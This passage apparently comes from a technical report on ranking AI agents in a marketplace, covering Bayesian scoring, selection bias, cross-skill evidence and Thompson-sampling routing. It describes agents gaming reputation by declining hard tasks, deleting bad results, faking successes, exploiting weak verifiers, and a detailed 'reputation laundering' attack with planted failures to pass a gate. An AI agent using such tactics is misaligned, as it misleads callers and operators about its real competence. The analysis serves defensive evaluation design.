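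The software around a model, called its scaffold, also affects results. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks with an extended Rasch model that separates the effects of models, scaffolds and tasks. Reliability ranges from 0, where differences in scores are all noise, to 1, where they all reflect lasting differences. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks tested each model with so few scaffolds. These results favour ranking complete agents, as a marketplace does. They also mean one agent's good record is weak evidence about another agent that runs the same model in a different scaffold.

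### When the operator decides who gets the work

Operators tend to send more tasks to agents that have done well. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this makes raw success rates lower than the true rates on average. An agent with a lucky start gets more runs, which pull its average back towards its true rate, whereas one with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its average tends to stay too low.

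The smallest example has two agents with one run each and a third run for whichever did better, or for the first agent if they tie. If both succeed 80% of the time, the first agent's expected average is 0.736 and the second's is 0.784. An operator who publishes raw averages could avoid this by running the chosen agent twice each time and averaging only the second runs, but this wastes half the data.

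A correctly specified posterior needs no correction for how the operator routes tasks, provided the routing uses only recorded data. The probability of the whole history is the probability of the results given the agents' success rates, multiplied by the probability of the routing choices given the earlier results. The routing part does not contain the unknown success rates, so it cancels out in Bayes' rule. Statisticians call the results of the runs that never happened "missing at random", meaning that the chance a result is missing may depend on the recorded results, but not on what the missing result would have been. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to Donald Rubin's work in 1976.

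*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) shows that the stopping rule must also be unconnected to the agent's ability. If an operator tests an agent privately and uses the results to decide how long its public trial should last, the posterior should include those results too.

Even an undistorted posterior can be far too low for a particular agent. If an agent that usually succeeds fails its only run, its posterior mean under a Beta(1, 1) prior is 0.33. That figure is right on average across all agents with the same record if the prior describes the population they come from.

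The prior matters again when the operator picks the agent with the best results. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) recounts Philip Dawid's 1994 argument that a posterior is the same whether one chose the agent in advance or because of its results. But suppose 100 agents all succeed 70% of the time and each has ten runs. About three of them will get all ten right, and a Beta(1, 1) prior will give those three a posterior mean of 0.92. A prior fitted to the population would keep their means near 0.70.

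No prior fitted to complete records would correct for an agent that selectively deletes results. Kristensen and Parner give the example of a study that runs to the end but keeps only the results up to the point where the running average was highest. An agent that did the same could always show a perfect record if its first run succeeded.

### When the agent decides what to accept

An agent that sees tasks before accepting them can decline the ones it expects to fail. Suppose callers offer agent B 1,000 invoices, of which it would get 700 right. B declines the 250 that look worst, 170 of which it would have failed. It then succeeds on 620 of the 750 it accepts, a rate of 0.83. The posterior converges to 0.83 as runs accumulate. This rate is correct for the kind of invoice B accepts but too high for an invoice B has not yet seen. The missing runs are not missing at random, because B declined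 those invoices for seeming likely to fail.

How far an agent can raise its score depends on how well it predicts its failures. B's choices in the example match those of an agent that, given one task it will pass and one it will fail, is more confident about the one it will pass 83% of the time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured about that level for two small models in the first steps of simulated household tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found only 53% to 64% for three larger models that inspected software tasks before any attempt. At 64%, declining the same number of invoices would raise B's rate to only about 0.75. Those models date from early 2026 or before, so an operator shouldn't count on agents staying this bad at predicting failure.

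The household experiment also suggests a partial fix. The models could recognise hard tasks, but when they attempted the same task several times, their early confidence was a poor guide to which attempts would succeed. If the operator can measure the same difficulty that the agent sees, comparing agents on tasks of similar difficulty removes much of the advantage.

People also select tasks when their results are published. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey in which 66% of heart surgeons in New York said they would be less likely to perform a bypass on a high-risk patient, which counted in published figures, than an equally risky operation that did not.

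An operator that logs every offer can look for selective acceptance, but OAT-Lite has no field for declined tasks. The operator can check whether an agent's acceptance rate falls as tasks get harder. It can also pass the tasks agent B declined to other agents. If they fail more often on those tasks than on the ones B accepted, B was probably avoiding hard work.

The simplest response is to count refusals as failures. B would then score 0.62, which is too low, because it would have got 80 of the declined invoices right. If all 250 would have succeeded, the rate would be 0.87, so without further evidence the operator knows only that the true rate is between 0.62 and 0.87. Penalising refusals also encourages agents to guess. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for this effect. An honest refusal lets the caller try another agent before losing time or money. In Fradkin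 and Krishnan's model of a market for agents, much of the market's value comes from agents staying out when they know they can't do the job.

The scoring rule can change a ranking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks where the right choice was not to act, and normally failed any model that did nothing without explaining why. Giving these cases half credit barely changed the ranking. With full credit, one model gained 24 points and the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.81.

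Publishing two numbers is fairer than folding refusals into a single score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses coverage, the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. B's coverage is 75% and its selective risk is 17%. These figures show a caller that B's high success rate comes with many refusals, but not how B would have done on the questions it refused.

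Compulsory random tasks can fill that gap. The operator could let B decline as usual but then require it to attempt a random fifth of the declined invoices, without revealing beforehand which ones. If B gets 16 of those 50 right, the operator can estimate that it would have succeeded in 32% of all 250. The overall estimate is

(620 + 0.32 × 250) / 1,000 = 0.70,

with a standard error of about two points. Refusing a compulsory task should count as a failure, and the operator should compensate callers for the bad results they receive. It can exempt harmful requests and anything outside a scope that the developer declared in advance, such as handwritten invoices. Otherwise a specialist would look like an agent that avoids difficult work.

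### Testing the posterior on new runs

The operator can test the predictions of all these assumptions by setting some runs aside, computing each posterior without them and comparing the predictions with the results. The held-out tasks should be random and compulsory, because if X chose easy tasks in both the held-out runs and the rest, a posterior that ignored difficulty would pass the test.

The operator can compare the model's predictions with actual results in three ways. The first is to check calibration, which means that events with a predicted probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. The second is to check interval coverage, which means that 90% prediction ranges contain the actual result about 90% of the time. The third is to use a predictive score, which rates each forecast individually. A common choice is the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the predicted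 probability and x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a lower score is better.

Suppose X and Y each receive 100 new random tasks, half easy and half hard. X succeeds on 47 easy tasks and 25 hard ones, and Y succeeds on 49 easy and 30 hard. The table compares the pooled posteriors with those that treat easy and hard tasks separately.

| Agent and posterior | Predicted successes | 90% range | Actual successes | Brier score |
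|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, pooled | 90 | 84 to 96 | 72 | 0.23 |
| X, by difficulty | 72 | 62 to 83 | 72 | 0.15 |
| Y, pooled | 78 | 70 to 86 | 79 | 0.17 |
| Y, by difficulty | 78 | 70 to 85 | 79 | 0.13 |

X's pooled posterior fails all three comparisons. Y's pooled posterior passes the first two because half of Y's old tasks were also easy. But its Brier score is worse than that of the version that uses difficulty, because it predicts the right total without indicating which tasks are likely to fail.

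Good calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecast is useful. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the forecasts one model made when reviewing finished work, which reduced the average calibration error to 0.01. The rescaled forecasts distinguished successes from failures no better than the originals, because rescaling does not change the order of the forecasts.

Interval coverage is the best test for correlated runs, because correlation can make the predicted ranges too narrow even when the average prediction is correct. The test needs many agents, since even a good 90% range misses one time in ten. Among 40 agents, about four results should fall outside their ranges, but about 16 would if the operator ignored a design effect of 3.7 and the new runs came in similar batches.

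A check can fail because one of the model's assumptions is wrong or because an agent has changed since the earlier runs. To narrow down the cause, the operator can repeat the comparison by caller, difficulty and date to see where the errors concentrate. Mistakes by the verifier may not show up, because the same verifier usually judges both the old and new runs.

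## Using evidence from one skill to judge another

All of Agent B's 200 runs were on invoices. If B's developer now lists it for expense receipts too, the operator could start B from the prior, as if it had never worked before, count the invoice runs in full, or count them at a reduced weight. Reducing the weight is usually the most accurate option, but it lets an agent earn a score on a skill it doesn't have.

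### Why one score per agent misleads

In the security audit example from Chishti and colleagues, the agent whose security work was checked only by automated scanners has also succeeded in 92% of 500 debugging tasks. The other agent, whose audits were reviewed by experts, has succeeded in 88% of 50 debugging tasks. A single overall score favours the first agent for the audit, although nearly all of its record is debugging. They solve this by giving each agent a separate reputation card for each type of task, with no credit carried from one card to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly describes reputation as a portfolio of credentials for specific contexts.

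General-purpose models also specialise. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 leading models on ten benchmarks. GPT-5 had the highest average, 66.0%, but came tenth in software repair, where it solved 16.7% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3%. Using the best model for each benchmark would have raised the average to 69.2%. For 20 small models on 15 benchmarks, the same method would have raised the average from 68.0% to 73.1%.

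### Why evidence per skill is thin

Dividing a record by skill leaves fewer runs for each estimate. Suppose an agent has done 20 tasks, five in each of four skills, and succeeded at four of the five in each skill. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, its overall success rate exceeds 0.62 with 95% probability. For any single skill, the corresponding bound is only 0.42.

Real records can be even sparser. On the three blockchains in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, rated agents averaged only 2.0 to 6.8 feedback records each. Reviewers also choose their own tags for feedback, so nobody can reliably sort it by skill. Scores tagged "review" mixed five-point and hundred-point scales. An operator needs a fixed list of skills before it can compute anything for each one.

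Narrowly defined skills match a caller's task better but leave fewer runs to compute each score from. Even a narrow score can omit something important. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) tested a narrow score on software that selects websites for users' requests. Re-ranking the candidates by a single posterior mean, computed from similar earlier requests with a Beta(1, 1) prior, lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 2.2 to 3.7 points.

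### Partial pooling

Partial pooling means estimating each skill from its own runs plus a limited amount of evidence from the agent's other skills. If p is the agent's success rate on those other skills and w is the weight given to it, the estimate after s successes in n runs is

(w × p + s) / (w + n).

Suppose B has read one of its first two receipts correctly. Its invoice rate is 0.80, and the operator gives that rate the weight of eight receipt runs. The estimated receipt rate is (8 × 0.80 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.74. A Beta(1, 1) prior without borrowing would give 0.50. As B reads more receipts, the invoice rate affects the estimate less.

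*Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Naive Bayes* (2026), a paper on classification, uses a prior of this form and calls the weight a concentration parameter. The right weight depends on how much an agent's success rates differ between skills, and the operator can calculate it with the variance formula used to fit a prior to a population. If the average rate is 0.80 and the rates typically differ by about 13 points, the right weight is 8. If they typically differ by 30 points, the weight falls below 1, so the invoice record counts for less than one receipt run.

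Benchmark results suggest that many skills are correlated. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that most subjects are closely related to one general ability, with mathematics and physics among the clearest exceptions.

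These correlations may overstate how much an operator should rely on evidence from one skill to judge another. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that new models are better than old ones at everything, which makes all skills look related, but a marketplace mostly has to choose among agents of the same generation. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so the decline is uncertain.

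### Xia and Wang's estimator

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examine both the benefit of borrowing and how an attacker can exploit it. They set the amount of borrowing with a coupling strength, β, between 0 and 1. An agent's score on skill k is

(nₖoₖ + β × Σ nⱼoⱼ) / (nₖ + β × Σ nⱼ),

where n is the number of runs on a skill, o is the average result of those runs, and the sums cover the related skills j. With β = 0, each skill stands alone. With β = 1 and every skill treated as related, the formula gives one overall score. At β = 0.1, B's 200 invoices count as 20 receipts, so its receipt score is (1 + 0.1 × 160) / (2 + 0.1 × 200) = 0.77.

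Unlike the earlier formula, this rule sets no upper limit on borrowed evidence. If B had read 20,000 invoices, they would outweigh 1,000 receipts. The rule also has no prior, so an agent's score depends entirely on its runs, however few there are.

Xia and Wang also tried an adaptive version, which multiplies β by the correlation between the two skills across agents and uses no evidence from the other skill if the correlation is negative.

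They first simulated 12 agents with four skills, split into two related groups, and ran 500 trials for each combination of settings. They measured routing regret, the true success rate of the best agent for a skill minus that of the chosen agent, averaged over skills. When the agents were very different and each had one run per skill, borrowing evidence across skills reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. A coupling of 0.1 was enough for nearly all of the benefit.

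The advantage of borrowing evidence from other skills disappeared as runs accumulated, because each skill's own record became reliable. A single overall score was good enough when agents were much alike. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing with a fixed β did slightly worse than the alternatives, by 0.018, but the adaptive version avoided this loss.

The large improvement also came from a pool with extreme differences between agents. On Xia and Wang's measure, two agents in that pool typically differed by about 60 points on a skill, compared with 22 points in the real pool they studied next.

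### The gain on AppWorld

AppWorld is a simulated world of nine everyday apps that agents operate through 457 programming commands, according to *AppWorld Challenge*. Xia and Wang used the published results of 14 agents on the same 168 tasks and treated each task's main app as the skill, which gave seven skills. They compared three ways of assigning the tasks.

| Choice of agent | Average score | Tasks completed |
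|---|---|---|
| One agent for all tasks | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| The best agent for each task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Choosing the agent by app raised the score by 0.041. Different agents did best at phone tasks, payments and music. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

Xia and Wang turn this comparison into a test that an operator can run on existing logs. The test supports scoring each skill separately if choosing agents by skill gains at least 0.03, choosing them by task gains at least 0.05, and no agent is best at everything. The set of 168 tasks meets all three conditions, but the harder set does not.

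The gain of 0.041 is probably too high, because the same runs were used both to pick the best agents and to score them. If three agents each completed half of all tasks and had no specialities, different agents would often lead on different apps by luck, given the average of 24 runs per app here. If their failures were also independent, choosing by app would appear to raise the completion rate by about 5 points, the same as the gain in the table. This apparent gain would be smaller if the agents failed on the same tasks, and larger if there were more closely matched agents.

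Luck could also explain part of a pattern that Xia and Wang attribute to correlated skills. When they divided the 168 tasks by difficulty, the gains rose to between 0.059 and 0.089, and the correlations between skills fell. But each agent then had only 9 to 12 runs per app, compared with about 48 on the harder set. Fewer runs inflate the apparent gain and weaken the measured correlations even if the agents stay the same.

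An operator can avoid this problem by choosing agents on one half of the runs and scoring them on the other half. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separated choosing from scoring in this way when they tested software that selects a model for each question. Always picking a model that answers correctly would have beaten the best single model by 10 to 31 points, depending on the benchmark. The best practical method achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. The last row of the AppWorld table is therefore an upper limit that operators should not expect to approach.

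The AppWorld comparison also doesn't measure the benefit of borrowing, since it uses each app's own results. With 24 runs per app, borrowing has little left to improve. The agents in the pool also use older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The best agent completed 49% of the tasks, while Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* lists a pass rate of 73% for Qwen3-14B.

### Reputation laundering

Sellers exploited reputations earned on other sales long before there were AI agents. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a scheme that Kerr and Cohen studied in 2006, in which a seller builds a reputation by dealing honestly in cheap goods and then uses it to cheat on expensive ones. *ReputationPro* (2013) treats this as one case of a broader problem that also arises between product categories.

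Reputation laundering is an attack in which an agent uses a good record on one skill to get tasks that require another. Xia and Wang added an attacker to the AppWorld pool that had a perfect record on simple_note, a note-taking app, but was useless at phone tasks and had no recorded runs on them. Honest agents' results on the two apps had a correlation of 0.86, so using results on one app to judge agents on the other looked justified. At β = 0.1, the attacker received all the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94.

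That figure must be the loss on phone tasks alone, because the paper defines regret as an average over all seven apps, and losing one app could add at most 0.14 to that average. The loss for callers with phone tasks is still almost total.

A single note-taking run is enough. Suppose the attacker has B successful runs on the easy skill and none on the target skill. Its score on the target skill is

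(0 + β × B × 1) / (0 + β × B) = 1.

B and β cancel, so the score is perfect after one run and no higher after 24, for any β above zero. Limiting how many easy runs an agent can accumulate therefore doesn't help, and neither does lowering β. Honest agents have attempted phone tasks and sometimes failed, so they score below 1 and lose the work.

The error is using note-taking runs to predict performance on a different skill. Signed logs and better verifiers don't stop the attack, because every note-taking run in the record really happened and succeeded. Returning to one overall score would not help either, since the attacker's overall record is also perfect.

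The attack can also mislead an operator about whether to keep separate scores. For this pair of apps, the value of choosing by skill was 0.19 in the test on honest agents. It fell to −0.06 when the attacker was included as a candidate for best overall agent. The attacker's average of 1.00, earned only on notes, made it look better than the best phone agent, which scored 0.94.

### Four defences

Xia and Wang tried four defences at β = 0.1.

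| Defence | Regret under attack | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing for an agent without runs on the target skill | 0 | The attacker has no phone runs |
| Borrowing in proportion to the measured correlation | 0.94 | The two skills really are correlated |
| A cap on borrowed evidence | 0.94 | The attacker's score has nothing else in it, so a smaller amount still gives 1 |
| Flagging agents with perfect easy records and no target runs | 0.94 | The flag found every attacker but did not change the routing |

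The first defence, called a zero-evidence gate, is the only one that worked. It also kept the honest agents' scores intact. But honest newcomers to a skill get no credit for related work until someone gives them a first task in that skill.

An attacker can pass the gate by attempting one phone task and failing it. Borrowing then resumes, and the score becomes

0.1B / (1 + 0.1B).

With 64 note-taking runs, this is 6.4 / 7.4 = 0.86, which was enough to win the phone tasks again. Xia and Wang tried at most 64 runs, and an attacker with two or more planted failures never won in that range. By the same formula, an attacker with two failures would need 128 runs, but has no reason to plant a second one.

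Passing the gate may not be as expensive as they say, because an agent that callers pay to take notes could complete 64 tasks at a profit. The gate also works only if the attacker fails its first phone task. An agent that succeeds at 10% of phone tasks has a 10% chance of getting the first one right, which would give it a perfect score of 1.

### Adding a prior

One run has so much power because Xia and Wang's estimator contains no prior. They did not test a version with one, but its effect on the attacker's score is easy to calculate. With a Beta(1, 1) prior and β = 0.1, B successes on the easy skill and no runs on the target skill give a posterior mean of

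(1 + 0.1B) / (2 + 0.1B).

The last column of the next table also limits all borrowed evidence to the weight of two runs.

| Easy runs, all successful | Xia and Wang's estimator | With a Beta(1, 1) prior | With the prior and a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

After one run, the attacker scores barely more than an agent with no record, and it needs more than 20 runs to exceed 0.75. An honest agent with 24 phone runs and an average result of 0.94 would have a posterior mean of 0.90, not counting any evidence borrowed from other skills. The attacker would need 83 easy runs to overtake it, or 175 if it also had to fail one phone task to pass the gate.

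A prior alone only increases the number of easy runs an attacker needs, since enough of them still bring the score close to 1. The cap limits the score to (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.75 however many runs the attacker collects. Capping failed in Xia and Wang's experiment because borrowed evidence made up the attacker's entire score. When the formula includes a prior, a cap stops borrowed evidence from outweighing it.

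The cap must apply to all related skills together. If each of six other apps could contribute two runs, an attacker with perfect records on all six would reach 13/14, or 0.93.

A cap of 2 would not be safe for every skill. On a hard skill where the best honest agent succeeds 60% of the time, an attacker scoring 0.75 would still outrank it, and keeping the attacker below 0.60 would require a cap of less than half a run. The calculation leaves out how the cap affects honest agents, which an operator would have to measure by simulation or on past runs. For example, a newcomer that is excellent at phone tasks would score no more than 0.75 until it had done some.

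The posterior mean also doesn't show how little the operator knows about the attacker. At the cap, the attacker's posterior is Beta(3, 1), and its 5% bound is only 0.37. The honest agent with 24 phone runs has a far higher bound, so sorting by the bound would put the honest agent well ahead.

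## Turning posteriors into a ranking

Sorting by the lower bound instead of the mean can change the order even when nobody is cheating. In the invoice example, Agent A has succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and Agent B in 160 of 200, while Agent C has just registered. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, Agent A ranks first by the mean, but Agent B ranks first by the lower bound.

| Rule | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
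| Posterior mean | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 5% bound | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.05 | B |
| Probability of being best | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.14 | A |
| Expected rank (lower is better) | 1.49 | 1.88 | 2.63 | A |

C ranks last under every rule. A ranks first by posterior mean because its record is slightly better so far, but B ranks first by lower bound because its record is twenty times as long as A's.

The mean is the right guide for a caller with a single invoice, because a wide posterior doesn't make the next run riskier than a narrow one with the same mean. The bound matters more to a caller committing 1,000 invoices to one agent. There is a 5% chance that A's true rate is below 0.64, in which case the caller should expect more than 360 wrong totals. The bound also limits the damage if the prior is too generous, because the prior matters most for agents with short records.

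The order by mean and the order by bound both depend on the operator's settings. Under the fitted prior Beta(14, 6), B leads by mean as well. If the operator asked for 70% certainty instead of 95%, A would lead by bound, 0.79 to 0.78.

### Probability of being best and expected rank

The operator estimates each agent's probability of being best by drawing one success rate at random from each posterior, noting which agent has the highest, and repeating this thousands of times. This measure favours agents with little evidence, because their wide posteriors include both very high and very low success rates, and only the very high ones affect the chance of coming first. If nine more agents with no runs joined C, each of the ten would have a 7% chance of being best and would rank above B, whose chance would fall to 4% despite its 160 successes.

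Medical researchers have the same problem when they rank treatments. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against ranking treatments only by their probability of being best. In *Exercise Interventions for PTSD*, resistance exercise had a 47.9% probability of being the best treatment, compared with 40.4% for yoga, but yoga had the better average rank. The estimate for resistance exercise was especially uncertain.

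With only two candidates, the measure may ignore uncertainty altogether. *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods* (Rücker and Schwarzer, 2015) shows that if both posteriors are normal, the candidate with the higher mean always has the higher probability of being better, however uncertain its estimate. In the paper's example, one treatment has a 59% probability of being better, although it is also much more likely to do very badly.

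Expected rank takes every position into account. An agent's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other agent is better. B is better than A with probability 0.32 and C is better than A with probability 0.17, so A's expected rank is 1.49. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* (Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg, 2009) used this method to compare pregnancy rates at 13 Dutch fertility clinics. The clinics in fourth and fifth place had expected ranks of 5.0 and 5.1, so they were almost level. Expected rank suits a published list because it shows when agents are this close, but it doesn't show how uncertain each position is.

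Lingsma and colleagues also estimated "rankability", the share of the observed differences that is real rather than due to chance. It was 0.9 for the clinics, and they suggest that a value above 0.7 is reasonable. If invoice agents' true success rates had a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, rankability would be 0.50 with 20 runs per agent and 0.83 with 100. Reaching 0.7 would take about 47 runs.

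### Showing close agents as tied

The probability that A is better than B is only 68%, so ranking A above B overstates the operator's certainty. An operator could show two agents as tied unless the probability that one is better is at least, say, 95%.

Ties are common even on large benchmarks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed a leaderboard of 173 entries that had all attempted the same 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks and re-ranked the entries on each one. The two joint leaders, both at 79.2%, came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. An operator can get similar figures for a marketplace by drawing from the posteriors.

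Comparing neighbours in the list isn't enough to form tiers, because A may tie with B and B with D even though A is clearly better than D. Xu and colleagues instead calculate a range of plausible ranks for each entry. Starting from the top, they add entries to a tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. The leading tier had 13 entries with 80% ranges, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%, so an operator should state which level it uses.

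An operator can compute rank ranges for each agent separately or for all agents together. In an example from *csranks* (2024), a separate range puts the United Kingdom's true rank in mathematics between 7 and 23, with about 95% confidence. If an operator publishes such a range for every agent, some will probably be wrong. Simultaneous ranges are usually wider, so that all are correct together 95% of the time. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) points out that they also provide a shortlist, since any candidate whose range starts at 1 could be the best. A caller could then choose from the shortlist by price or speed.

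Luck also inflated the two leaders' scores, by 0.9 points according to Xu and colleagues' estimate. Seven of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

### How a ranking limits its own evidence

Callers who follow a ranking also determine which agents get the chance to improve their records. If every caller chose the agent with the highest lower bound, B would receive every invoice, and C's bound would stay at 0.05 even if C could read 95% of invoices correctly. Ten successes in a row would lift C above B, but C would get no invoices to read.

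Sorting by mean has the same problem. A would get the work at first, but a single failure would lower its mean to 0.77, below B's 0.80. A would then get no more invoices unless B's mean fell that far, even if the failure was bad luck.

Exploration breaks this loop by sending some tasks to agents that are not at the top. Thompson sampling does this without a fixed quota. For each task, the software draws one success rate at random from each agent's posterior and chooses the agent with the highest draw. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) traces the idea to a 1933 proposal by Thompson.

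Each agent's chance of getting the next task therefore equals its probability of being best, which is 60% for A, 26% for B and 14% for C. If C gets the task, its chance of getting the following one drops to 2% if it fails and rises to 25% if it succeeds. The bias towards agents with uncertain estimates is a drawback in a published list, but it is useful here because those agents are the ones worth testing. An unlucky agent's chance never reaches zero, and it recovers while the agent is idle if the operator gives runs less weight as they age.

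Callers get worse results when exploration sends their tasks to weaker agents. An operator could limit exploration to cheap tasks that are easy to check and use the lower bound for the rest. Thompson sampling also isn't suitable for a published list, because the order would change with every draw.

Software that routes requests between language models already offers this method. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a version that updates its beta distributions from users' preferences, which are closer to ratings than to verified outcomes. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that when the method pools all queries, each model's counts converge to its overall accuracy, so the software can't learn to send each kind of task to a specialist.

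Agents may inflate their results to get more tasks. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, studied a model in which each agent can inflate its own results by a limited total amount. They proved that the extra loss under Thompson sampling grows at most in proportion to that total, however the agents time their manipulation. Intuitively, a fixed number of false successes matters less as real runs accumulate. If an agent's true success rate is ten percentage points below the best agent's and it fakes ten successes, its average looks better than the best agent's only until it has about 100 runs.

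The guarantee is much weaker if an agent can exploit a flaw in the verifier on every run, because total manipulation then grows with the number of tasks. The guarantee also assumes that agents can't lower the best agent's results. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker that could do so ruined two similar selection rules with very little manipulation.

### REDEREF

In *Training-Free Agentic AI*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested Thompson sampling on a team of 16 language-model agents. Their system, REDEREF, chooses among ten generalists and six specialists that have their own reference material in fields such as law and biology. Each task combines questions from four to six agents' fields, so no single agent can complete it.

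The system draws from each agent's beta posterior and calls the agent with the highest draw. A judge then decides whether the result succeeded, using automatic checks where possible and a language model otherwise. After a failure, the system adds the judge's criticism to the request and chooses again. The agent that just failed can't be chosen for a set number of rounds, so that one mistaken verdict in its favour doesn't get it called again immediately. Hosseini and colleagues interpret an agent's posterior as the chance that calling it improves the current answer, not the chance that it can do the whole task.

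They compared this system with one that chose agents at random but was otherwise identical.

| Measure | Random choice | REDEREF |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 96.46% | 96.65% |
| Tokens used, relative to random choice | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Agent calls, relative to random choice | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Time to success, relative to random choice | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Unhelpful agents tried per task | 6.62 | 5.65 |
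| Helpful agents tried per task | 4.92 | 5.01 |

REDEREF saved time and money but completed almost the same share of tasks as the random system, because that system could also keep trying until it succeeded. Even with REDEREF, more than half of the agents tried were unhelpful. Judging by the last two rows, the total number of agents tried fell by only about 8%, less than the 17% reduction in agent calls.

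The system was also slow to learn which agent to use. Over 55 electrical engineering tasks, the specialist's posterior mean rose from 0.50 to 0.84. But the average number of rounds before the system chose that specialist fell only from 8.11 in the first half of the tasks to 6.86 in the second. Trying 16 agents in random order would take 8.5 rounds on average to reach the specialist.

In another test, the biology agent worked normally for 50 tasks and was then forced to give poor answers for the next 50. Its average posterior mean fell from 0.35 to 0.23, and its number of useful contributions fell from 12 to zero. The fall in the posterior mean is better evidence that the system detected the change, since an agent forced to give poor answers could hardly contribute anything useful even if the system kept calling it.

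Hosseini and colleagues also calculated that the judge's mistakes multiply their upper bound on Thompson sampling's total loss from choosing weaker agents by 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1). A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 would increase the bound by a third. The proof assumes the same error rates for every agent, which keeps the best agent in first place. The assumption failed badly for Li's 35 coding agents. If one agent exploits weak checks, Thompson sampling can settle on that agent and send it nearly all the work.

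### How AgentRank-UC computes a score

REDEREF keeps one posterior per agent. Krishanamachari and Rajesh designed the OAT-Lite record for an algorithm called AgentRank-UC, which keeps one posterior for each combination of caller, agent and task type. AgentRank-UC then combines these posteriors with data on how often callers choose each agent.

The first step smooths the success rate by taking the posterior mean of the caller's discounted counts. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the bookkeeping firm's 37 successes in 40 calls to Agent B give a posterior mean of 38/42, or 0.90.

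The second step combines this estimate p with the other averages in the record:

utility = k₁ × log(p / (1 − p)) − k₂ × log(1 + delay) − k₃ × log(1 + cost) − k₄ × risk + k₅ × quality.

The operator chooses the weights k₁ to k₅, which strongly affect the ranking. If all five are 1, halving the delay raises the utility about as much as doubling the odds of success. For example, B could gain about as much by cutting its average delay from 2.2 to 1.1 seconds as by raising its success rate from 0.90 to 0.95.

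The third step builds two graphs with links from callers to agents. In the usage graph, the weight of a link is N, the number of calls after discounting. In the competence graph, it is

N × log(1 + exp(utility)).

The logarithm keeps the weight positive and increases it with utility. The formula then multiplies the logarithm by N, the number of calls, although Krishanamachari and Rajesh say the logarithm prevents call volume alone from dominating. Suppose a caller has used B 40 times and A 10 times, and the logarithmic term is 1.5 for B and 3 for A. B's competence weight is 60 and A's is 30, even though A has higher utility.

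The fourth step divides each caller's weights by their total, so that every caller distributes one vote in each graph. The fifth step calculates how much influence each agent ends up with, using the idea behind PageRank. For usage, the equation is

x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v,

where x lists the agents' shares, P holds the callers' votes (Pᵀ is its transpose) and v is a prior distribution over agents. A vote from a highly ranked agent counts for more. The teleport weight α, often 0.85 in PageRank, is the part of each agent's share that depends on votes, while the rest comes from the prior. The same kind of equation gives each agent's competence share, y.

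These are called fixed-point equations because the shares on the left must match those on the right. The program starts from the prior and applies each equation repeatedly until the shares stop changing. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that there is exactly one solution and that each round multiplies the remaining error by at most α. With α = 0.85, 43 rounds reduce the error at least a thousandfold.

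The last step multiplies the two shares together, with a setting p between 0 and 1 that controls how much usage counts:

score = xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ, rescaled so that all scores add up to 1.

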